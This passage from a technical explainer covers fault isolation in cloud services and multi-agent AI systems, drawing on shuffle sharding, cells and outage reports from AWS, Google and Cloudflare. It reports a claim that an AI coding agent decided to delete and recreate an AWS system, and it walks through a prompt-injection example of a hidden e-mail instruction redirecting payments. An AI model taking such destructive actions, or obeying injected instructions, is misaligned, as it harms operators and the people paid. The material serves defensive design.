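This led AWS to accept some delay in exchange for availability. Route 53 typically offers only one stripe from each of its more than 50 locations, so if the route to one location fails, a resolver has three other places to try. Offering all four stripes from every location would let every question go to the nearest one, but if the route there failed, a resolver would lose all four name servers at once, often for about five minutes while the internet updated its routes. AWS also releases software one stripe at a time, so a bad release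 that breaks a whole stripe still leaves every domain with three working name servers.

During an attack, AWS can move the targeted domain to dedicated capacity, which it claims will not affect any other customer's domain. But btw.media cites reports that an attack in 2019 caused intermittent errors over about eight hours, and that filters flagged legitimate queries as part of the attack. AWS said that countermeasures by a few internet providers also made lookups of some AWS names fail. Shuffle sharding cannot prevent that kind of harm, since a filter can block queries for a customer's domain even when all of the customer's name servers are healthy.

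### When many tenants cause trouble at once

All the figures so far assume a single harmful tenant. The Kubernetes design document includes a program that calculates the effect of several. The table below shows results calculated with the same method for an invented service with 100 workers and five per tenant. The calculation assumes that harmful tenants disable all their workers, that they are a small minority of a large number of tenants, and that all other tenants retry. The table compares shuffle sharding with 20 fixed shards, which are separate groups of five workers each.

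| Harmful tenants | Others blocked, shuffle sharding | Others with all five workers left | Work for each surviving worker | Others blocked, fixed shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 75 million | 77% | 1.05 times normal | 5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7% | 1.7 times normal | 40% |
| 50 | 67% | almost none | 4.3 times normal | 92% |

With ten harmful tenants, shuffle sharding blocks about 1% of the others instead of 40%. But on average 40 of the 100 workers are down, and the other 60 must handle nearly all the work. If those workers were more than about 60% busy beforehand, the 99% of tenants who should be safe get slow or failing service.

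With fifty noisy tenants, shuffle sharding may lose its advantage over fixed shards. A third of the other tenants still have a working worker, but they all share about eight workers, which would probably fail under more than four times their normal load. Fixed shards would block 92% of tenants, but the other 8% would be unaffected because their workers get no extra traffic. Brooker says the isolation is strong if only a relatively small portion of customers are noisy.

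The number of harmful tenants depends partly on what the operators count as a tenant. In the company with 1,000 agents, one team's faulty update could make all 50 of its agents send the same poison pill. If the service assigns workers to each agent separately, it has 50 harmful tenants and the last row of the table applies, but if it assigns them to each team, it has only one. An attacker who can open 50 accounts can likewise become 50 harmful tenants. A similar problem can arise in Kubernetes, where bad behaviour spreads across all the queues if operators separate requests by user name but the behaviour follows some other grouping.

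The size of the hand also matters. With 100 workers and ten harmful tenants, hands of two block about 3% of the other tenants, hands of five about 1%, and hands of 20 about 10%. Harmful tenants can easily cover every worker in a small hand, and a few of them can disable most of the pool if hands are large. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* gives similar figures for the queues of its central server. With 32 queues and hands of 12, one heavy user (an "elephant") has a 1 in 226 million chance of blocking a given light user (a "mouse"), but the chance rises to 11% with four elephants and 99% with sixteen. With 1,024 queues and hands of six, the chance is below 1 in two million even with sixteen elephants, though the extra queues take up memory.

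### Infima and limits on overlap

AWS published its methods in Infima, an open-source library from the Route 53 team that has two ways of assigning machines to tenants. The simpler one calculates each tenant's set of machines from a hash. The service needs no record of earlier sets, and even the caller's own program can do the calculation, but overlaps are left to chance. The other method picks machines at random, checks each new set against all earlier ones, and rejects any that overlap too much.

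In AWS's example, each tenant gets four of 20 workers, and no two tenants may share more than two. If workers were assigned at random, about 1.3% of pairs of tenants would share three or four. Checking each assignment for overlap prevents this but limits the number of tenants. Each tenant's four workers contain four different groups of three, and no two tenants may have the same group of three. Since 20 workers form 1,140 such groups, the service can have at most 1,140 / 4 = 285 tenants, even though there are 4,845 ways to choose four workers from 20.

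Infima can also account for availability zones. If eight workers are split evenly between two zones, it can assign each tenant two workers from each zone, so that no tenant depends on a single zone. This reduces the number of possible four-worker combinations from 70 to 36.

AWS also mentions recursive shuffle sharding, which assigns workers at several levels to isolate "a customer's customer". For example, a provider could assign eight of its 100 workers to the company with 1,000 agents, and each of the company's 20 teams could get two of those eight. If one team crashed both its workers, most other teams would still have at least one, and the provider's other customers would lose at most two each.

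### Cortex: isolation against an even load

Cortex is an open-source database for monitoring data, such as the memory use of each server in a company. It writes each measurement to three servers, called ingesters, and needs confirmation from two. Grafana Labs' *How shuffle sharding in Cortex leads to better scalability and more isolation* (2021) explains why the company's engineers, who had read AWS's article, added shuffle sharding. Before the change, every tenant's data was spread across all the ingesters, so losing any two could stop the service for everyone. The risk increased as clusters grew from ten or 20 servers to hundreds.

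Shuffle sharding is off by default in Cortex. To turn it on for ingesters, operators choose it as the sharding strategy and set the number of ingesters per tenant with `-distributor.ingestion-tenant-shard-size`, which they can override for individual tenants. In the documentation's example of a cluster with 50 ingesters and four per tenant, two random tenants have a 71% chance of sharing no ingesters, a 26% chance of sharing one, 2.7% of sharing two, 0.08% of sharing three and 0.0004% of sharing all four.

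The last figure overstates the isolation. Each measurement needs two working copies out of three, so a tenant that loses two of its four ingesters can no longer write some of its data. If a harmful tenant crashes its four ingesters, about 2.8% of other tenants will have this problem because they share at least two of them, which is still far fewer than 100%.

Grafana Labs had to decide how many servers, called ingesters, to give each tenant. If each tenant gets only a few, tenants rarely share the same ones, but a large tenant overloads its servers while others are idle. Grafana Labs made the number proportional to the tenant's data and tested different ratios in a simulation with 60 to 70 servers and 1,000 tenants, who had 100,000 series on average. With one server for every 40,000 of a tenant's series, a failure of two servers affected less than 1% of tenants, but the fullest server held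 1.5 million series and the emptiest 750,000. With one for every 20,000, the load varied by roughly 20% and the failure affected about 2% of tenants. Grafana Labs uses 20,000 to 30,000 in production, which gives an average tenant four or five servers. A tenant with a million series would get 33 to 50, so in a cluster of 60 to 70 servers the largest customers could still do widespread damage.

When a querier crashes, Cortex by default immediately gives the tenant a healthy replacement. If the tenant keeps sending a query that crashes queriers, it crashes the replacements too, so assigning it only four queriers no longer limits the damage. Operators can therefore make Cortex wait before replacing a crashed querier, and the documentation suggests a delay of one minute. During that minute the harmful query has no new machines to crash, but a tenant whose querier crashed for another reason also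 has to wait for a replacement. *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding*, a guide for the related log database Grafana Loki, recommends the same delay.

### Why stored data makes it harder

Any queue can take a new request, but a query for old data has to reach a server that holds it. Cortex therefore has to keep each tenant's hand stable when operators add or remove servers. The division method above, like the modulo rule for cells, would give most tenants a new hand. *Shuffle sharding and zone awareness* (pracucci, tomwilkie and pstibrany, 2020), a Cortex design document, describes a ring instead. Each ingester owns several points on the ring. The program generates a fixed series of random numbers from the tenant's identifier, and each number selects the ingester at the next point. If the tenant already has that ingester, the program moves along the ring to the next one the tenant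 doesn't have. Drawing another number instead could change the rest of the hand. With this method, a new ingester replaces at most one other in each hand.

Reducing the number of ingesters assigned to a tenant is harder. If a tenant goes from eight ingesters to four, the queriers have no record of the original eight and may miss data on the four it no longer uses. The documentation's workaround is to make the queriers search all ingesters before the reduction, and to narrow the search again only once the old data is available elsewhere.

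Using many different combinations of servers also makes some data loss more likely when several servers fail permanently. Suppose a service keeps three copies of each record on 99 servers, and three servers are destroyed at random. If the service uses all 156,849 possible groups of three, some data is certain to be lost, but only about one record in 157,000. If it uses 33 fixed groups, there is a 1 in 4,753 chance of losing a whole group, and with it 3% of all records. The average loss is the same. *Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) found that many data-centre operators prefer rare, large losses, because every incident has a high fixed cost, however small the loss. It reports that restricting the combinations reduced the probability of data loss in a Facebook storage cluster from 22.8% to 0.78%. For stored data, operators may therefore want far fewer combinations than shuffle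 sharding offers.

### Shuffle sharding inside cells

Unlike cells, shuffle-sharded combinations of workers overlap. This allows millions of combinations from 100 workers, but it also connects all tenants through the workers they share. Extra load can spread through the whole pool, and so could a fault that passes from a worker to its other tenants. AWS's *FAQ* on cells advises using shuffle sharding within a cell but never across cells, because a cell should not share its state. It adds that the method is "a bit trickier for stateful components".

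Suppose operators divide 100 workers into ten cells of ten and assign each tenant two workers from its own cell. Each cell has 45 possible pairs, so a harmful tenant fully blocks about 2% of the others in its cell, or 0.2% of all tenants. If operators assigned pairs from all 100 workers instead, a harmful tenant would block only 0.02%. But with cells, a release that goes to one cell first, or an overload that spreads through a cell, reaches at most 10% of tenants.

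Airbnb's experience suggests that a system with overlapping combinations of shards also needs some separate compartments. *Sharding a GraphQL Gateway for Blast Radius Reduction* (Zhang and Sahin, 2026) describes the gateway that handles more than 70% of the company's API traffic, the requests that apps and other programs send to its systems. About 600 modules from different teams run in the gateway, and one bad query could bring it all down in 10 to 15 seconds. The engineers divided it into 30 shards and assigned each type of query to two of them, so only about 0.2% of pairs of query types share both shards. This required an extra component in front of the gateway, which adds a step to every request.

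Fixing an identified problem still took about three hours. The engineers then added rules that apply before shuffle sharding. These can block a harmful query or send a noisy one to its own shard, much like the quarantine cells that AWS recommends. The time needed for a fix fell to about ten minutes.

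## What have real outages shown about cells?

AWS runs several of its own services in cells and publishes reports on its largest outages, so outsiders can check how the cells behaved. Reports from 2020 and 2024 cover two failures of the Kinesis service in the Northern Virginia region. A report from 2025 covers an outage in the same region of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

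### Kinesis in 2020: cells behind a common front end

Kinesis carries continuous streams of data, such as log entries or clicks on a website, from the programs that produce them to the programs that analyse them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), many back-end cells processed the streams. The cell router was one undivided fleet of many thousands of servers, which checked callers' identities, limited how much they could send and forwarded each request to the right cell.

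Each front-end server kept a map of which cell held which part of each stream. To keep the map up to date, it exchanged messages with every other front-end server, using a separate thread for each. The number of threads on a server therefore grew with the size of the fleet. In a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 servers, each server needs 4,999 of these threads. Adding 100 servers means each server needs 5,099, including the original 5,000.

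On 25 November 2020, between 2:44 and 3:47 a.m. Pacific time, AWS added a relatively small number of servers to the fleet. The existing servers took up to an hour to detect the new ones and open threads to them. The extra threads pushed every server over its operating system's thread limit. The servers could no longer finish building their maps, and without usable maps they could not forward requests. The first alarms went off at 5:15 a.m.

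The engineers suspected the new servers early on and began removing them as a precaution, but they saw many errors that the new servers didn't seem to explain. They confirmed the cause at 9:39 a.m. and then had to restart the whole fleet. Building a map used the same resources as handling requests, so a server that came back too quickly would respond slowly, look unhealthy and be taken out again. The engineers could add only a few hundred servers an hour. Kinesis was back to normal at 10:23 p.m., about 17 hours after the first alarms.

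Dividing the back end into cells helped little that day, because customers could reach the cells only through the front end. A size limit on the front end would probably have prevented the outage. If the 5,000 servers in the example formed ten groups of 500 and exchanged messages only within their group, each server would need 499 threads. Operators could then add capacity as an eleventh group, and the existing servers would need no more threads.

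The fault also spread to services that used Kinesis. Cognito, which handles sign-ins for customers' applications, sent usage data to Kinesis and could store it for a while if Kinesis was unavailable. The long outage triggered a dormant bug in this storage, and Cognito's web servers got stuck. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, could not process most of its measurements. Lambda had to send measurements to CloudWatch whenever it ran a customer's program, and unsent measurements filled its servers' memory. AWS's staff could not post to the public status page in the usual way because their tool for this depended on Cognito.

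In response, AWS said it would use fewer, larger front-end servers, set alarms on thread counts and move a few big internal users, including CloudWatch, to a separate front-end fleet. In the medium term, it would "greatly accelerate the cellularization of the front-end fleet". AWS had started that work before the outage but had not finished because it was a large job.

### Kinesis in 2024: a fault that stayed in its cell

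On 30 July 2024, one Kinesis cell failed for almost seven hours while the others kept working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* doesn't mention the front-end fleet, so it doesn't show whether AWS kept its 2020 promise about that fleet.

By then, AWS reserved some cells for its own services and others for customers. It was also gradually moving cells to a new design, in which a management program monitored a cell's servers and divided the shards, or portions of streams, among them. The program had worked well in many cells for months. The cell that failed served AWS's own services and had an unusual workload, with a very large number of shards that each carried very little data. The failure developed in five steps:

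1. At 9:09 a.m. Pacific time, a routine software update began in one of the cell's availability zones. It took servers out of service in turn, and the management program moved their shards to other servers.
2. The program balanced the servers by the amount of data they handled. These shards carried hardly any, so it gave a few servers a huge number of them.
3. Every server regularly sent the program a status message listing all its shards. The messages from those few servers became so long that they arrived late and delayed messages from others.
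4. The program concluded that healthy servers had failed and reassigned their shards as well.
5. The reassignments overloaded a component that set up secure connections. By 2:45 p.m., requests to the cell were slow or failing.

The engineers reduced the load and added capacity, and the cell was back to normal at 9:37 p.m.

Taking servers out of service was enough to start the chain of events, so the new software version was not at fault. Releasing the management program one cell at a time had not revealed the problem. Cells run the same software but don't necessarily have the same workload. A defect that depends on the workload can therefore be released to many cells before it reaches one whose workload triggers it.

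Customers' own streams were in other cells and kept working. But CloudWatch Logs, which stores the log entries that customers' programs write, used the failed cell as a buffer. Some customers' programs on AWS's Elastic Container Service (ECS) were set to wait until CloudWatch Logs had accepted each entry, and these stopped responding. Programs set not to wait, which risks losing entries, ran normally. Lambda customers were missing logs and could not tell whether all their programs had run successfully. S3, AWS's file storage service, was also late in sending notifications of file changes, and AWS finished delivering the backlog almost 36 hours after the failure began.

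The blast radius of this failure therefore depends on whether one counts cells or users. Suppose a region has 20 equal Kinesis cells and one of them carries every customer's log entries. If that cell fails, only 5% of Kinesis is down, but all customers have trouble with their logs. AWS could spread the log entries over five cells, so that one failure would affect only a fifth of the entries. But a failure in any of the five cells would then affect CloudWatch Logs, so the average loss would stay the same, as it does when operators divide an ordinary service.

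### DynamoDB in 2025: three updaters and one record

Programs in Northern Virginia find DynamoDB through one domain name, which leads to the addresses of the service's load balancers. On 19 October 2025, all these addresses disappeared. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two kinds of program kept the list of addresses current. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the load balancers and each one's share of the traffic. Enactors copied the plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS ran three Enactors in three availability zones so that losing one zone would not stop the updates. AWS used a single plan for the whole region to make capacity easier to manage.

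The system had a race condition, a defect that appears only when programs happen to finish their work in a particular order:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
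4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's regional name. It didn't repeat its check, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use, and the name no longer had any addresses.

After that, no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair the record by hand. The three Enactors ran independently in separate zones, which would have protected them against a power cut, but they could still collide because they all changed the same record. A single Enactor would have been more vulnerable to a power cut but would have avoided such collisions.

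New connections to DynamoDB failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m. The whole event lasted until 2:20 p.m. because other services did not recover when DynamoDB did.

Much of the delay came from EC2, which rents out virtual machines. An EC2 program holds a temporary lease on every physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it regularly. EC2 cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a valid lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that they expired before it finished, and it put them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. the engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the program, and by 5:28 it had all its leases again.

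EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some new virtual machines started without a working connection. The system that monitors AWS's load balancers tested these machines, got changing results and repeatedly removed healthy capacity. Engineers switched off its automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. Network settings reached new machines at normal speed from 10:36, and AWS lifted its last limits on EC2 at 1:50 p.m.

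Two divisions did help. DynamoDB kept working in other regions, so customers with copies of their tables there could use them. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy while EC2 could not start new ones, an example of the static stability that AWS recommends. But the separation between regions was incomplete, because Redshift, a data analysis service, looked up certain user accounts in Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers could not use those accounts to run Redshift queries in any AWS region.

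Cells could not help DynamoDB's own customers. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes AWS specialist Yan Cui as writing that the faulty program managed DNS records for "the regional cells of DynamoDB". Programs that used the regional name could not find any of these cells, however many there were.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, add tests of how EC2 recovers its leases, and better control incoming work when queues are long. These measures should make a repeat less likely and less severe, but AWS did not say it would divide the regional DNS plan.

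### Google Cloud in 2025: a policy that reached every region

All three AWS failures stayed mostly within one region. In June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage in all its regions at once, although each region ran its own copy of the failing program. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), identifies the program as Service Control. It checks whether a request to a Google service is allowed, for example whether the customer has reached a usage limit. Each copy had its own database of policies, but Google replicated policy changes to all regions within seconds because usage limits apply worldwide.

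On 29 May, Google began installing a new version of Service Control, one region at a time. The version contained new code for checking limits, which could not handle a policy with blank fields. Nobody noticed the flaw, because the code ran only for a kind of policy that did not exist yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy of that kind with blank fields. It was in effect a poison pill. Replication copied it to every region, where Service Control read it, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

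Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and used an emergency switch to turn off the new code everywhere within 40 minutes. Small regions recovered first. In some large regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the policy database, and the us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

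Releasing the code region by region gave little protection because the new code never ran during the release. A gradual release properly tests code only if it also includes the data that the code will use. If Google had released the policy gradually too, the first region would have crashed within seconds, and engineers could have stopped the change there. With gradual releases of policy data, a customer's usage limit would differ between regions for a while, but Google has accepted this drawback. It promised to spread replicated data in steps, with time to detect problems, even where the business needs near-instant consistency.

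Google also promised to put new code in critical programs behind switches that are off by default, and to make Service Control "fail open", meaning it lets requests through if one of its checks breaks. Failing open suits a usage limit, where the worst result is that some customers use too much, but it would be dangerous for a check that decides who may read a customer's data. Google promised to notify customers faster too, and listed this as a task again after an outage in London in October 2026.

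### Cloudflare: a file on every machine

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers its customers' web pages and blocks attacks on their sites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. The model needs a file listing which traits of a request, called features, to consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network to react quickly to new bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

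On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions in a database, which gave a query access to a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set to use, so it listed features more than once in the file it produced. The file usually had about 60 features, but now it had more than the 200 that the software on Cloudflare's machines could accept. The software failed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers had replaced the file with an older one, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

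The engineers had introduced the permissions one part of the database at a time, which made the fault harder to recognise. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already changed, so the whole network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software at the time. The old version kept working with the bad file but gave every request a score of zero, as though it came from a bot. Customers on the old version who used the score to block bots turned away real visitors, while those who did not use it noticed nothing. On the new version, the file stopped everyone whose traffic used the bots module. Running two versions therefore protected some customers, but Cloudflare did not plan this, and doing so permanently would mean maintaining both.

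On 5 December, another near-instant global change of settings caused a second outage, which affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare responded with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", whose main aim was to release settings as gradually as software.

The programme itself led to another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an attempt to automate the removal of internet address ranges that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. A clean-up program was supposed to request the ranges awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty, and the server returned all ranges that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The program began deleting them one after another and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that speed it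 would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Deleting the ranges in sequence limited the damage only because an engineer noticed and stopped the program before it reached the other three-quarters. Tuber and Trumic promised a circuit breaker that would automatically stop a program that withdrew too many ranges too quickly.

Cloudflare declared the programme complete in May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026). It now releases most internal settings through a system called Snapstone, which sends them out in stages, monitors the effect and reverses them if problems appear. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the previous one. Cloudflare has also started dividing its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. In the service that runs customers' programs, changes go to non-paying customers first and reach the most critical groups more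 slowly.

Cloudflare claims that the fault of November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That seems plausible, because the faulty file immediately caused errors, which automatic monitoring can easily detect. A file that made the bot scores slightly less accurate might pass through every stage undetected.

### How much does a common cause matter?

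The policy record, the feature file and the DNS plan were all common causes of failure: each disabled many components that were supposed to be separate. A simple model from reliability engineering shows how strongly even a rare common cause affects the chance of a total outage. Suppose each of n cells is down for a share q of the time, and a fraction β (beta) of that downtime comes from a cause that stops all the cells together. The rest comes from independent faults. The probability that all cells are down at a given moment is then approximately

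βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

With ten cells, each down 0.1% of the time, q is 0.001. If the failures were independent, β would be zero and the probability of a total outage would be 0.001^10, or 10^-30. If 5% of the downtime has a common cause, β is 0.05, so the first term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the second is too small to matter. That averages about 26 minutes of total outage a year, which could come as one outage of more than four hours every ten years.

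The number of cells makes almost no difference once there are two:

| Cells | All down, if failures are independent | All down, if 5% of downtime has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000050 |
| 10 | 10^-30 | 0.000050 |

Cells are still worthwhile in this example. An undivided service that was down 0.1% of the time would have nearly nine hours of total outage a year, 20 times as much as the service with cells. But cells can't reduce total outage by more than that factor of 20, which equals 1/β, unless the operator also reduces the common cause. Making each cell's own hardware more reliable would spare customers some downtime, but all ten cells would still be down together for 26 minutes a year.

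The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always stops every cell, whereas the Cloudflare outage of February 2026 reached a quarter of the address ranges. The 5% is also an assumption, and the true value probably varies a lot between services. A company that sends every setting to all cells at once presumably has a higher β than one that releases settings in stages.

Common causes can also be physical. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure that stopped one of its three London zones in October 2026. The building had two power lines, but one was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut the other. Two controllers were supposed to start the generators. The second would have helped if the first had broken down, but both ran the same program and read the same sensors. Those sensors still measured voltage on the disconnected line, so both controllers wrongly detected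 power in the building and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out a few minutes later.

The failure also harmed customers in the other two zones. Traffic moved there and overloaded them, and some control programs kept calling components in the zone that had lost power. One service, Apigee X, was supposed to keep three copies of its data in three different zones, but a wrong setting had put two of them in the zone that failed, and the service could not continue with only one. Bigtable, a database, kept working as designed where customers had set up copies in several zones.

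Physical distance between availability zones doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that damage during the conflict with Iran affected several zones in AWS's Bahrain region at once and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. AWS has told customers that it can't restore data held only in that region.

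### Failures that companies do not publish

We can't tell from outage reports how often cells work, because companies mostly publish the failures that cells did not contain. AWS commits to publishing a report when an event has "broad and significant customer impact", for example when it affects a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. It need not publish anything if a cell fails and only a small share of customers notice. Its list has 18 reports from April 2011 to October 2025.

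This can distort the picture a lot. Suppose a service has ten cells, and over ten years each cell fails 20 times, 19 times on its own and once together with all the others. If all the failures last equally long, 5% of each cell's downtime has a common cause, as in the calculation above. In total, 190 failures stayed within one cell and one affected all ten. If the operators publish a report only on the total outage, readers will see the one time the design failed and none of the 190 times it worked.

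Small failures sometimes become public through leaks. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was down in one region. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* says that AWS never shared its internal report, and that the Financial Times learned of the 13-hour interruption from unnamed sources. The sources blamed an AI coding agent that had decided to delete and recreate the system. Amazon replied that an employee had set access rights incorrectly, and called the event "extremely limited". It also said that it reviews incidents internally whatever their effect on customers. Those reviews could show how often AWS's compartments contain faults, but outsiders cannot read them.

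Even a fault that stays inside a compartment may do a lot of harm without leading to a full report. In May 2026, overheating in one data centre disrupted one of the six availability zones in Northern Virginia. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had trouble with its core functions for more than five hours, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. In July, AWS's list of reports still had no entry for the event.

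The published reports are also the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check only parts of them. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors websites and networks, recorded errors at about the time Cloudflare gave and saw that they came from servers failing to process requests, not from broken connections. But only the operators know which settings, maps and plans their cells share, and they decide what to leave out of their reports. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, notes that AWS's report on DynamoDB did not address why the outage took so long to resolve.

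The two Kinesis outages are the closest these reports come to comparing a divided service with an undivided one under the same conditions. In 2020 a fault in the common front end disrupted the service across the region for about 17 hours, and in 2024 a fault inside one cell disrupted that cell for about seven hours. The difference fits the argument for cells, but the faults were different, and AWS had changed much of the software in between. Even in 2024, a fault in a common layer might have stopped all the cells.

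There are also too few large outages to measure their frequency well. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, put AWS's availability just after the DynamoDB outage at 99.84% over one year and 99.95% over five. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five, so one event would account for most of both. An estimate made a week before the outage would have looked far better, although the race condition was already in the software.

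## Do compartments work when the fault is contagious?

In the Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages, one faulty record or file reached nearly all compartments at about the same time. A contagious fault instead spreads from one compartment to the next, and each damaged compartment becomes a new source. Operators therefore have some time to stop it, but they must search more places each day.

### Which pattern stops which fault

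The table below matches the five kinds of fault to the three patterns.

| Fault | Bulkheads | Cells | Shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Stop it at the limit | Stop it at the edge of the cell | Stops most of it, if few tenants cause it and callers retry |
| Poison pill | Stop it only if the pools are on separate servers | Stop it, unless cells copy the harmful data to each other | Confines it to one tenant's workers, if callers retry |
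| Bad deployment | No effect if every pool runs the same code | Slow it, if operators update one cell at a time | No effect by itself |
| Corrupted or hostile content | Little effect, unless they limit messages between agents | Stop it if no content crosses, otherwise slow it | May help it spread through workers that several tenants use |
| Defect common to every copy | No effect | No effect | No effect |

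Cloud operators have long experience with overload, poison pills and bad deployments. The entries for corrupted or hostile content are mostly deductions, because engineers designed these patterns for servers that slow down or crash.

Unlike a worker crashed by a poison pill, an agent with a false belief keeps working and spreads the fault through its ordinary output. Suppose the company's finance agent reads the false record that invoices are due after 90 days. It writes a payment schedule, a planning agent turns the schedule into a cash forecast, and another team's agents use the forecast to set a budget. Correcting the original record would not fix the schedule, the forecast or the budget.

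A limit on requests hardly helps, because an agent needs only one request to save a false payment term.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes cascades that travel through messages, memory, tools and executed actions at once, while each agent looks normal on its own. Its monitor estimates how strongly each agent influences the others through each channel, and raises an alarm when that influence grows and starts to reinforce itself. In the paper's tests, the monitor detected cascades earlier and more accurately than filters that check messages individually, and added less than 1% to response times. But to follow a fault from cell to cell, such a monitor would need to see every cell's traffic, which would make it another component that the cells share.

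### Five boundaries around an agent

Cells separate one group of tenants from another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, the survey from July 2026, looks at separation inside the system that agents form with their users, tools and surroundings. It sorts the research by five boundaries:

- **User and agent:** a user's text should remain a request or data, and should not override the developer's rules.
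- **Agent and tool:** a tool's description and output should inform the agent without taking control of its decisions.
- **Agent and execution:** the system should be able to check or block a decision, such as paying an invoice, before it takes effect.
- **Agent and agent:** a message from one agent should count as a limited contribution, and other agents should not treat it as a command.
- **System and environment:** web pages, e-mails and retrieved documents should remain observations.

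Each boundary has a contract that sets out how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass, and crossing the boundary is a violation only when something exceeds that contract. The survey classifies a failure by the first boundary it violates and treats later violations as propagation. Suppose a supplier's e-mail contains a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account. The purchasing agent may read the e-mail safely, but if it treats the text as an instruction, the first violation occurs at the boundary between system and environment. If it then tells the finance agent to use the new account, and the finance agent pays, the fault has propagated across two more boundaries.

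This approach suggests a way to separate cells while still letting useful information through. The survey recommends interfaces with fixed data types and limited powers. For example, two cells could exchange amounts and dates but no free text. This would block the hidden instruction in the e-mail, but the false payment term of 90 days would still pass because it is an ordinary number.

According to the survey, researchers have fairly mature tests for attacks through users and outside content, but have studied isolation between agents and the repair of stored information less systematically. Many tests cover only one boundary, although real failures often cross several. The survey also recommends testing whether agents keep the label showing where information came from when they summarise it. Without that label, the next agent can't distinguish a supplier's claim from the company's own policy.

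### How overlapping shards can carry a fault

Under shuffle sharding, two tenants may share a worker, and that worker can carry a contagious fault from one tenant to the other. The estimate below applies a standard result about random networks to shuffle sharding. It is not a published finding about any running service.

If each worker is drawn as a point, each tenant with two workers is a line joining two points. In the worst case, a worker with corrupted content passes it to every tenant it serves, and each of those tenants passes it to its other worker. The fault then reaches every worker connected to the first by a chain of lines.

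With n workers and m tenants, each worker serves 2m/n tenants on average. If pairs are random, this is also roughly the number of further tenants that can carry the fault onwards from each newly reached worker. When the number is below one, the fault soon runs out of new workers. When it is above one, which means more than n/2 tenants, one large connected group tends to form. In a big pool, the share S of workers in that group satisfies

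S = 1 − e^(−2mS/n)

because a worker stays outside the group only if none of its tenants links it to a worker inside.

With 100 workers and 25 tenants, a fault that starts at a random worker reaches about two workers on average, including the first. With 60 tenants, the large group contains about 31 workers, and it grows to 58 with 75 tenants, 80 with 100 and 94 with 150. If the fault were a poison pill instead, one harmful tenant among 100 would have about a 2% chance of fully blocking at least one of the other 99.

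A contagious fault spreads more easily when each tenant is assigned more workers. With n workers and k per tenant, a large group of workers linked by shared tenants starts to form at about n / (k(k − 1)) tenants. For 100 workers and five per tenant, that is only five tenants. Fixed pairs would contain faults much better, since a fault in one pair could reach only those two workers and the tenants assigned to them.

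In practice, a tenant will not always carry the fault to its other worker. If it does so 10% of the time, the large group starts to form at 500 tenants instead of 50. A service with 20 teams as its tenants would stay below that threshold. But if the company treated each of its 1,000 agents as a separate tenant, a fault that spread past the first few workers could still reach about 80 of the 100.

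The problem also depends on whether workers keep notes or stored answers for their tenants, because a worker that keeps nothing from a request can't pass false information to the next tenant. AWS's advice to use shuffle sharding only within cells matters even more for contagious faults. If operators divide the 100 workers into ten cells of ten, a fault can spread to all ten workers in its cell, but overlapping shards can't carry it to other cells.

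### How fast does a fault cross between cells?

Most cells exchange something, even if it is only a monthly report or a tool update. Permeability is how freely messages, data, tools or money cross a boundary between compartments. A simple model shows how permeability affects the spread of a fault.

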